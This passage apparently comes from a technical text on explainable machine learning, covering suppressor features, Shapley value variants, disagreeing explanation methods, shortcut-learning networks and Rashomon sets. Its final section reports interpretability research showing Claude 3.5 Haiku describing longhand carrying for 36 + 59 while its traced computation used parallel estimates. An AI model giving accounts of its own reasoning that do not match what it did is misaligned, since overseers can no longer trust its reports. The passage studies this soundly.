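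A suppressor that passes this check can still be unsafe to use elsewhere, because the classifier relies on the relation between the two noises, which may be different there. If the noises were unrelated at a new hospital, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 81%, and the hospital would do better with X₁ alone. The concern that the correction may not work on a hospital's equipment could therefore be a very good objection to a suppressor, while its lack of connection to the disease is a weak one.

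### Removing suppressors from a local explanation

Pattern gives one set of scores for a whole linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extended it to single predictions of non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal (*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, 2025).

PatternLocal starts from an ordinary local explanation, such as LIME's, with its list of weights w. It then takes real examples from the training data, giving more weight to those near the input in question, and calculates the surrogate's output ỹ for each. Finally, it gives each feature j a new score,

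aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where the covariance and variance are calculated over the weighted examples, and λ is a small number that keeps the result stable. The new score measures how the feature varies with the surrogate's output among real examples. The researchers deliberately use the surrogate's output and not the true label, because scores based on the label would explain the task and not the model.

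They illustrate it with a problem that no linear model can solve. There are two signals, s₁ and s₂, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. A disturbance d contaminates the measurements:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The best classifier uses x₃ to remove the disturbance d and calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁·s₂. Near any particular input, its slopes satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, so x₃ has a non-zero weight unless w₁ and w₂ are equal, and LIME reports that weight. But x₃ has zero covariance with the surrogate's output, because that covariance is the variance of d multiplied by w₁ − w₂ + w₃. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, PatternLocal reduced the importance of x₃ to almost zero.

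This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which may not hold close to the input. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the examples are spread roughly equally in every direction, even if the features are correlated across the dataset, and PatternLocal's scores become proportional to LIME's weights again. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to include the correlation between the features but narrow enough for a linear surrogate to fit the model.

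Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images of Tetris-like block shapes on a noisy background. In some versions the noise was smooth, so background pixels carried information about the noise covering the shapes and could act as suppressors. The researchers counted only the shapes' pixels as important. PatternLocal matched these pixels much better than the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did better when the shapes could move and rotate, except when the noise was smooth. In that case it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than two standard edge-detection filters, and sometimes did worse.

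An edge filter doesn't use the model at all. It scored well because the shapes had sharp outlines, so a high score on this test is evidence that a map marks the shape, but not that it describes the network. The researchers also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions. In the examples they show, the edge filters failed and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

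Some of PatternLocal's improvement probably has nothing to do with suppressors. In the sample images, its advantage was clearest with unsmoothed noise, which contains no suppressors. Averaging over many training examples may also smooth out an erratic surrogate. The researchers tuned each method's settings on a separate set of images by comparing its maps with the known answers, which a hospital wouldn't have. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and several others had none.

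PatternLocal also needs training data that resembles the input, and privacy rules may prevent access to such data. It assumes that a given position represents roughly the same thing in every example. This is reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard angle but not for holiday photographs, where the same pixel may show sky in one picture and a face in another.

Even when the correction works perfectly, it changes what the score measures. A score of zero for age would reassure a doctor that the model doesn't use age as a risk factor, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what happens if the age field is blank or wrong.

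### Two kinds of Shapley value

Correlated inputs cause a different problem for Shapley values, because there are two common ways to fill in the inputs not yet included in the calculation.

Interventional Shapley values, which some researchers call marginal, keep the known inputs fixed and draw the others from the dataset without regard to the known ones. Observational values, also called conditional, draw the others from cases that are consistent with the known ones. If S is the set of known inputs, the two versions replace f(S) in the Shapley formula with

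interventional: E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

observational: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where E is an average, small x stands for the values in this case and capital X for values that vary across the dataset. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent.

For example, suppose a model's output is a person's waist measurement, expressed in standard deviations above the average. The model never receives body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height, but BMI has a correlation of 0.8 with waist measurement. For someone who is one standard deviation above average on both, the interventional values are 1 for waist and 0 for BMI. The observational values average each input's contribution over the two possible orders. If BMI comes first, knowing it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and the waist measurement adds the last 0.2. If the waist measurement comes first, it adds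 1 and BMI adds nothing. The averages are 0.6 for waist and 0.4 for BMI.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in American health records. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. BMI's interventional Shapley value was zero for everyone, but its observational value was not, and including BMI in the explanation reduced the relative importance of the other features. Changing the list of features to be explained therefore changes the observational explanation of the same model.

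Assigning importance to a feature that the model never saw can be useful, even though it looks like a mistake to a developer. For example, a lender may remove race from a model that still relies on features correlated with race. An observational explanation that includes race could expose this, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks of the correlations would too.

The interventional version has its own weakness, because it separates values that normally occur together. A large loan normally has a large monthly repayment, but the software may combine the large loan from one record with the tiny repayment from another and run the model on the result. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for observational values, warns that a model's output for such implausible combinations has little practical relevance and can make the explanation misleading. This matters less for a linear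 model, in which a change in an input has the same effect everywhere, than for a flexible model that was not trained on such cases.

Neither version removes suppressors. For the two-input classifier with X₁ = 0.6 and X₂ = 1.2, the results are:

| Shapley value | X₁ | X₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.42 | −0.85 | −0.43 |
| Observational | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

X₂ is independent of the class, and knowing it alone leaves the expected output at zero, as one would hope. Knowing X₁ alone raises the expected output to 0.44, and adding X₂ then lowers it to −0.43, a change of −0.87. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders therefore gives X₂ essentially all the credit for the output.

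### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of the Shapley value depends on what the explanation is for, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending website would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant wants to know how to change the model's decision, and changing features the model doesn't use won't help.

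The result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model, an input's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the score changes when someone sets that input to the average. The experiment is therefore best seen as illustrating the definition. It also changes each input separately, whereas an applicant who takes out a smaller loan will have a smaller monthly repayment too.

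The second task was closer to scientific research. Using gene activity measurements from patients with leukaemia, the team simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus some noise. They then trained a Lasso model to predict the response and tried to recover the 40 genes from its explanations. This time the observational ranking recovered more of them.

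Lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, although a model that selected a different one might be equally accurate. A dropped gene may be the one that affects the drug response. Observational values spread credit across the group, so a biologist is less likely to overlook that gene. But they can't identify which gene is responsible, so some of the credit goes to genes that don't affect the response.

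Replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a form of regression that shares weight among correlated inputs, also helped the interventional values recover more of the right genes. Training Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating what the observational values required took six hours.

Chen and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and that users must choose between them when the inputs correlate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, likewise assigns the interventional version to debugging and the observational version to finding what predicts the outcome in the data. Many users probably never make the choice themselves. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, compute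 interventional values by default.

People's preferences are a poor basis for choosing a variant. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to one that draws each missing feature separately, as if none were related. This variant creates even more impossible combinations of feature values than the ordinary interventional version.

### Fifty correlated features

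In June 2026, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino published *Explainability in machine learning*, which uses a simulation to test how much correlation between features matters to several popular methods. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median strength of about 0.20, and a few were stronger, a pattern they consider typical of economic data.

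The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Then they compared the resulting feature rankings with the ranking of the weights they had used to create the data. They did this 500 times, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and negative values mean that the order tends to be reversed.

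Agreement was close to 1 for every method when features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three features with the most influence on the target dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no influence moved up. A bank normally has one dataset, so it could not tell whether it had one of the bad runs.

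Cickovic and Serafino score the explanations against the process that generated the data, not against the fitted model. Their experiment therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that the methods are unreliable guides to what drives a model's behaviour. Suppose the target depends on loan size, but a random forest has learned to rely mostly on the monthly repayment, which correlates with loan size. A faithful explanation would rank the repayment first, and the researchers would count this as an error. The low scores combine errors in the explanations with differences between what the model learned and how the researchers generated the data.

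For linear regression, comparing the explanations with the model's fitted weights could have shown whether the model or the explanation put the wrong feature first. The results are still a serious warning for anyone who treats an importance ranking as a list of causes, because the wrong feature comes first either way.

The two authors suggest grouping correlated features, for example into credit history or income, and reporting one score for each group. This could also make suppressors less confusing. If a doctor saw a single score for "blood pressure and age", the model's correction for age would no longer appear as a separate, puzzling reason. The authors admit that choosing the groups can be a research project in itself when there are many features.

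### When two explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. They meant that the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. They didn't expect the raw numbers to match. One had seen a past bankruptcy appear as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason not to refuse it in another.

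The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on the same predictions. One model, a neural network, classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. For 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001 with each other.

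Some disagreement between methods is expected, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. Krishna and colleagues cite a later finding that all these methods approximate the model with a simple linear one, but over different neighbourhoods and with different definitions of a good fit. Two conflicting explanations may therefore each be correct about what they measure, but it is also possible that neither describes the model well.

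In a second study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the defendant model, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and asked which they would rely on. About half of the participants had also taken part in the interviews. Of the reasons participants gave for their choices, 33% concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

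If a data scientist discards explanations until one looks sensible, its agreement with expert opinion no longer counts as evidence. Someone who compared LIME with PatternLocal on the blood-pressure model would probably prefer PatternLocal because it leaves out age. They might then never learn that a mistyped age could change the diagnosis.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolved disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of the 14 who had met the problem and answered the question, seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and only two mentioned measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the 86% reported as relying on rules of thumb or being unsure what to do.

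Those two took the better approach, but such tests also suit one question better than another. In the two-input example, removing X₂ would lower accuracy from 97% to 87%, so a removal test would favour LIME over PatternLocal. That result is right for an engineer debugging the classifier, but not for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to the class.

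## A welfare-benefit network whose explanations look right

A model that corrects blood pressure for age is sound, although its explanation can look wrong. The opposite problem, an unsound model whose explanation looks right, is harder to catch because nobody has a reason to investigate. To demonstrate it, researchers need to know exactly what the model should have learned, so *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, uses an invented welfare benefit whose rules are all known.

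Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, had devised the benefit to test whether neural networks could decide legal cases. It helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have less than £3,000 in capital
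- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient

Twelve features determined the outcome of every claim. Each record also contained 52 features of random noise, so a network had to learn which 12 of the 64 features mattered.

### How to score 98.95% with four of the six conditions

Half of the claimants in the ordinary data were eligible. To create an ineligible one, the researchers picked one condition to fail, using each condition equally often, and filled in the features unrelated to that condition at random. Most ineligible claimants therefore failed several conditions.

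Bench-Capon calculated how accurate a network could be on such data if it tested only four of the six conditions and ignored the other two. Of 2,400 claimants, 1,200 are ineligible. For 800 of these, the condition picked to fail is one of the four, so the network rejects them. The other 400 were picked to fail one of the ignored conditions, but each also has about a one-in-two chance of failing any given tested condition. The network therefore wrongly accepts only 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 of them. That is 25 mistakes in 2,400, or an accuracy of just over 98.95%.

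Ignoring the age–gender and patient–distance conditions would lower a network's accuracy even less on the data that Steging and colleagues generated. Random contributions fall short in 26 of 32 combinations, and random capital is too high 70% of the time. The chance of passing the other four conditions is therefore 6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10, or about 1.4%, compared with 6.25% in Bench-Capon's calculation. A network that ignored age, gender, patient type and distance could score about 99.8%.

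### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues tested whether a network had learned one condition by building test sets in which every claimant met the other five conditions. The age–gender test had 1,000 men and 1,000 women at each age, with ages up to 100 in steps of five. Only age and gender could make these claimants ineligible, so a network had to have learned that condition to do well. The patient–distance test worked the same way. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) compares this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time.

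They also created a second kind of training data, in which each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. A network that neglects a condition makes many more mistakes on such data, so training pushes it to learn all six. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, of networks with one hidden layer over 50 runs:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age–gender test | Patient–distance test |
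|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2,400 cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| Single-failure, 2,400 cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| Ordinary, 50,000 cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| Single-failure, 50,000 cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

With either amount of data, someone who chose a network by accuracy on the ordinary test would have picked the one that had learned the rules less well.

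The scores of 60.22% and 64.44% are poor. Rejecting everyone would score 57.5% on the age–gender test, and approving everyone would score 50% on the patient–distance test. If all of the network's mistakes were wrong approvals, it approved about 70% of the ineligible claimants in each test.

The network had not fully learned the other four conditions either. It scored 80.98% on the single-failure test. If it had learned those four, it would have scored at least 83.3% even without knowing anything about age–gender or patient–distance, because only a third of the ineligible half fail one of those two conditions. Mistakes on eligible claimants can't explain the difference, since the ordinary test contains the same kind of eligible claimants and the network made almost no mistakes there.

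The networks could learn the two difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the noise, networks with two or three hidden layers scored 98% or more on both isolating tests, even after training on ordinary data. The ordinary data for the full benefit provided little training signal for these two conditions.

How much this matters in practice depends on who applies. Bench-Capon suggests that people who claim a benefit usually have some chance of getting it, so real ineligible claimants might fail only one or two conditions. The network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases would then do much worse than 99.80%.

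Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible cases, and the networks trained on about 35% of them. The networks scored roughly 98% to 99% on a general test. Another test isolated whether the act could be attributed to the person. The networks scored above 90% on it, but always answering "yes" would have scored 87.5%. When the act could not be attributed to the person, the networks with three hidden layers output 0.875 on average, although the correct output was 0.

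### What SHAP and LIME showed

Steging and colleagues then used SHAP to explain the welfare networks' predictions for 500 ordinary claimants, and averaged the size of each feature's Shapley values. They also examined 120 LIME explanations, which did not contradict the SHAP results.

In the explanations for the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, gender and patient type were missing from the 20 highest-ranked features, and distance ranked no better than noise. Someone who knew the rules would have seen from this that the network was not applying part of them.

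When the network was trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, patient type and distance ranked high and the noise features ranked lower than before. Gender was the only relevant feature that still had little importance, which is reasonable because it matters only for claimants aged 60 to 64. The ranking was much like that of the network trained on 50,000 single-failure cases, which had learned the rules almost perfectly. An expert comparing either ranking with the rules would have found little to object to.

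Some individual explanations may have contained a clue. The network correctly approved an 84-year-old woman who lived 74 miles from the hospital where her husband was an out-patient. Both methods sensibly counted her one unpaid contribution against her. But they gave little weight to patient type and distance, even though she would have been ineligible if her husband had been an in-patient. An expert could have noticed this, but only by working out what the rule required in her case.

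The 50,000-case network did use patient type and distance, as its ranking indicated, and its score on the patient–distance test had risen from 50.05% to 64.44%. But it combined the two features wrongly, and a feature ranking does not show how a model combines features.

### Three rules with the same importance scores

A small calculation shows how much a ranking can leave out. Suppose every claimant meets the other five conditions, half the patients are in-patients, and half the claimants in each group live near the hospital. The correct rule approves claimants who live near if their spouse is an in-patient, and claimants who live far away if their spouse is an out-patient. A lenient rule also approves claimants who live far away and have an in-patient spouse, and a reversed rule gets every case wrong.

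| | Correct rule | Lenient rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient, near | approve | approve | reject |
| In-patient, far | reject | approve | approve |
| Out-patient, near | reject | reject | approve |
| Out-patient, far | approve | approve | reject |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Average importance of patient type | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average importance of distance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

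The importances are average absolute Shapley values, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. For example, the correct rule approves a claimant who lives far away and has an out-patient spouse. The expected output is 0.5 before any feature is known. Learning only that the spouse is an out-patient leaves it at 0.5, because half of these claimants live far away. Learning the distance as well raises it to 1. In either order, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each feature's average over the two orders is 0.25. The same calculation for the other claimants and rules gives the averages in the table. A bar chart of these averages would be identical for a perfect model and one that is always wrong.

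The signs of the individual values contain more information. For the same claimant, both features get +0.25 under the correct rule and −0.25 under the reversed one. Under the lenient rule, patient type gets −0.125 and distance gets +0.375. But a single explanation doesn't identify the rule, because a model that approved anyone who lived far away or had an out-patient spouse would also give this claimant two positive values.

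An expert could learn much more about the rule by plotting the Shapley value of distance separately for in-patients and out-patients. But she would first have to suspect that these two features, out of 64, interact. If she suspects that, testing the network on all the combinations is simpler.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

On the ordinary test, the two networks trained on 50,000 cases differed by only 0.16 percentage points, yet one had learned the rules and the other hadn't. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many about equally accurate models for the same data the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The models whose error L is within some tolerance ε of the best achievable error L* form a Rashomon set:

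R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) attributes the Rashomon effect to noise, which makes it harder to tell from the data which model is better. The welfare labels had no noise, so the effect must have other causes too. Here, most ineligible claimants failed several rules at once, so a network could reject them without using every rule.

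Another cause is the randomness of training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in groups of 100, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training data, or which parts of the network were randomly switched off. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases. When they made the same prediction on tabular data, they also tended to share fewer top-ranked features. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations vary. Apicella and colleagues warn that different importance scores do not prove that the networks have different internal mechanisms.

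Explanations also depend on the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP rankings for cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For criminal defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, SHAP attributed the rating mainly to prior convictions in one tree-based model and mainly to age in logistic regression.

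Thackshanaramana's conclusion that the type of model determines the explanation is too strong. The models agreed on the yes-or-no answer but could have given quite different probabilities, and logistic regression was less accurate on average (79.2%, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the others). The study also calculated Shapley values with different software for the two types, which may account for part of the difference in explanations. Still, a defendant who is told that age was the main reason could easily have been told something else if another reasonable model had been used.

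Rudin sees the Rashomon effect as an opportunity because, if many models are about equally good, some are likely to be simple enough to read. A short decision tree for the welfare benefit would show how patient type and distance combine. But a readable model trained on the ordinary data could also leave out a condition, so someone would still have to compare it with the rules.

### Scoring explanations against an ideal answer

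Researchers often test an explanation method by comparing its output with an answer key, such as the part of a photograph that contains the object. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that this hides the differences between equally accurate models. If the same key is used for every model, a method scores well by giving the expected answer for all of them, whatever each model uses. For the welfare benefit, the explanations of both 50,000-case networks would score highly against a key that listed the 12 relevant features.

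Their objection also applies to keys taken from the model itself. Suppose a linear model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a similar model gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Common scores check only whether an explanation has the right top features, order or signs, so any explanation that makes both features positive and ranks the first one higher gets a perfect score for both models. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), gives a more extreme example in which weights of 0.99 and 0.01 get the same treatment as 0.99 and 0.98.

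This second argument is an objection to reducing weights to ranks and signs. Carmichael and Scheirer's comparison would distinguish these models, because it measured whether contributions had the right proportions. The argument against a single key for all models is stronger, because finer measurement can't fix a key that doesn't depend on the model.

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE that doesn't require a known correct explanation. For each prediction, AXE keeps only the n features that the explanation ranks highest. It finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features and uses the model's outputs for them to guess the model's output for the original case. The score is the share of correct guesses.

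In one example, a model outputs 1 whenever feature X₁ is positive and ignores X₂. The data forms four clusters, one for each combination of positive and negative values. AXE is close to 1 for an explanation that highlights X₁, because cases with similar X₁ values have the same output. It is about 0.5 for an explanation that highlights X₂, because cases with similar X₂ values have mixed outputs.

AXE uses only real cases, so nobody can fool it with a model that behaves differently on artificial ones, as the discriminating lender fooled LIME. Rawal and colleagues tested this with ten such models, built from lending and crime data. AXE always scored the explanation that named race or gender above those that named the decoy features. Two scores based on altering the inputs failed in 10 of their 20 tests. The tests favoured AXE, because each model used a single feature to decide real cases, so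 its output was easy to predict from that feature.

AXE measures whether the named features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature and the model ignores the copy, an explanation that names the copy gets the same score as one that names the original. AXE also ignores signs, so reversing every sign in an explanation doesn't change its score. Like a ranking, AXE can't distinguish the three patient–distance rules, because an explanation that names patient type and distance lets it recover the output perfectly under each rule, including the reversed one.

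That high score would be correct, since the explanation names the features the model uses, but it would not show that the model is sound.

### Testing explanations for consistency

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) also do not rely on known correct answers in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They use metamorphic testing, which checks software when nobody knows the correct output but people know how outputs should relate to each other. For example, if an explanation ranks one feature above another, changing the first should affect the prediction more than changing the second.

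They trained 85 models to predict house prices in California and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine. For each task, they kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time in 50 test cases and checked five relations. The table shows how often each failed:

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
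|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature affects the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
| Features with almost no importance have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
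| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were much better at finding the most important feature than at measuring its importance. A low score does not reliably rule out a shortcut, since a quarter to a third of the supposedly irrelevant features noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation (fourth row).

With LIME, nearly all the models had the same top feature. Spieker and colleagues can't tell whether this feature dominated every model or LIME hid differences between them. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons, but the models' responses rarely reflected this difference. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

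That is possible, but a fixed shift, like a gradient, doesn't measure the same thing as a Shapley value. A feature can contribute a lot to a prediction even if a small change to it has no effect. This is particularly true in the tree-based models that made up both sets, because their predictions change in steps. The failures in the third row are therefore weak evidence that SHAP was wrong. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the size of the shift.

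All five relations compare explanations with models, so the explanations of an unsound model could satisfy them all. The same technique can test the model itself if the relation comes from knowledge of the subject, here welfare benefits. A benefits officer who couldn't write down all six conditions might still know that the distance requirement for in-patients is the opposite of the one for out-patients. She could take claims that the office had correctly approved, change only the patient type, and check that the network rejects them all.

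## How a language model adds and how it says it adds

The welfare-benefit network output only a decision, so Steging and colleagues had to infer the reasons for it with SHAP and LIME. A language model can write an explanation of its answer when a user asks for one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares one such explanation, written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

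Researchers asked a language model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. A teacher would accept this explanation, but it doesn't match the steps the researchers found inside the network.

### A surrogate built from the network's internals

LIME fits its surrogate to a model's inputs and outputs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues built theirs from Claude's internal activity. Claude processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a series of layers. Attention layers, which move information from one token to another, alternate with layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each token. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things.

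The researchers therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of model that Chen, Li and Peng later used to look for shortcuts in image networks. It imitates the neuron layers using features that people can often interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. A companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gives the quantity that training minimises:

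Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

In the first sum, yₗ is the output of the neurons in layer l and ŷₗ is the transcoder's imitation of it. In the second, aᵢ is the activity of feature i, wᵢ is the set of weights through which the feature affects the layers, and λ and c are settings. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the second sum is roughly a count of active features. Training therefore favours an accurate imitation that uses few features at a time.

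The imitation is imperfect, with an error of about 22% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also hold fixed where the attention layers move information, using the pattern from the original model's run on that prompt. The result is called a local replacement model because another prompt would need different corrections.

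The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

With attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activity multiplied by a weight, and the later feature's total input is the sum of these effects. The researchers can therefore draw a graph of the contributions that lead from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential ones and group similar features by hand.

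### Two routes to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 had parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. Another worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combined the results. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision.)

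The features for combinations such as 6 and 9 work like a memorised table of one-digit sums. A short calculation shows why the network needs this step. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" received its input directly from the two digits, with a contribution u from the first and v from the second. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold. If this one is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one on the right must too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. The network avoids this by first recognising particular combinations and then grouping those with the same result.

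Claude's explanation was partly right, since the traced computation also uses the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But Claude wrote that the 9 in 95 came from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1, while the traced computation gets it from an estimate of the whole sum, without carrying. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, so the model had not used a different method there.

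Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described the same problem in systems that learn to justify their decisions from human-written examples.

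### Testing the routes by intervention

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues set the activity of groups of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to the negative of its normal value.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit route is suppressed, the estimate near 92 is mostly unaffected, and the answer becomes 98 |
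| Second number ends in 9 | The answer becomes 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The estimate is suppressed and the last-digit route is unaffected |
| Combination of 6 and 9 | The model's likely answers spread over a range of about five |
| Sum is 95 | The likely answers spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. The same reasoning predicts 92 for the second test, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

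The answer 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The effects on the other features are better evidence. In longhand addition, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should disrupt the tens. But in these tests, suppressing either route left the other mostly intact.

The same features also affected predictions in text that wasn't written as arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, and 1959 is the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is a good test because they had identified the features from sums and could predict how the last digit of the year should change.

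Other research supports the general account. Ameisen and colleagues report that an earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues, which analysed individual neurons, also found models using several rules of thumb in parallel to add. According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, several groups have re-implemented the tracing method and reproduced many of the original findings.

### A diagnosis that a doctor would recognise

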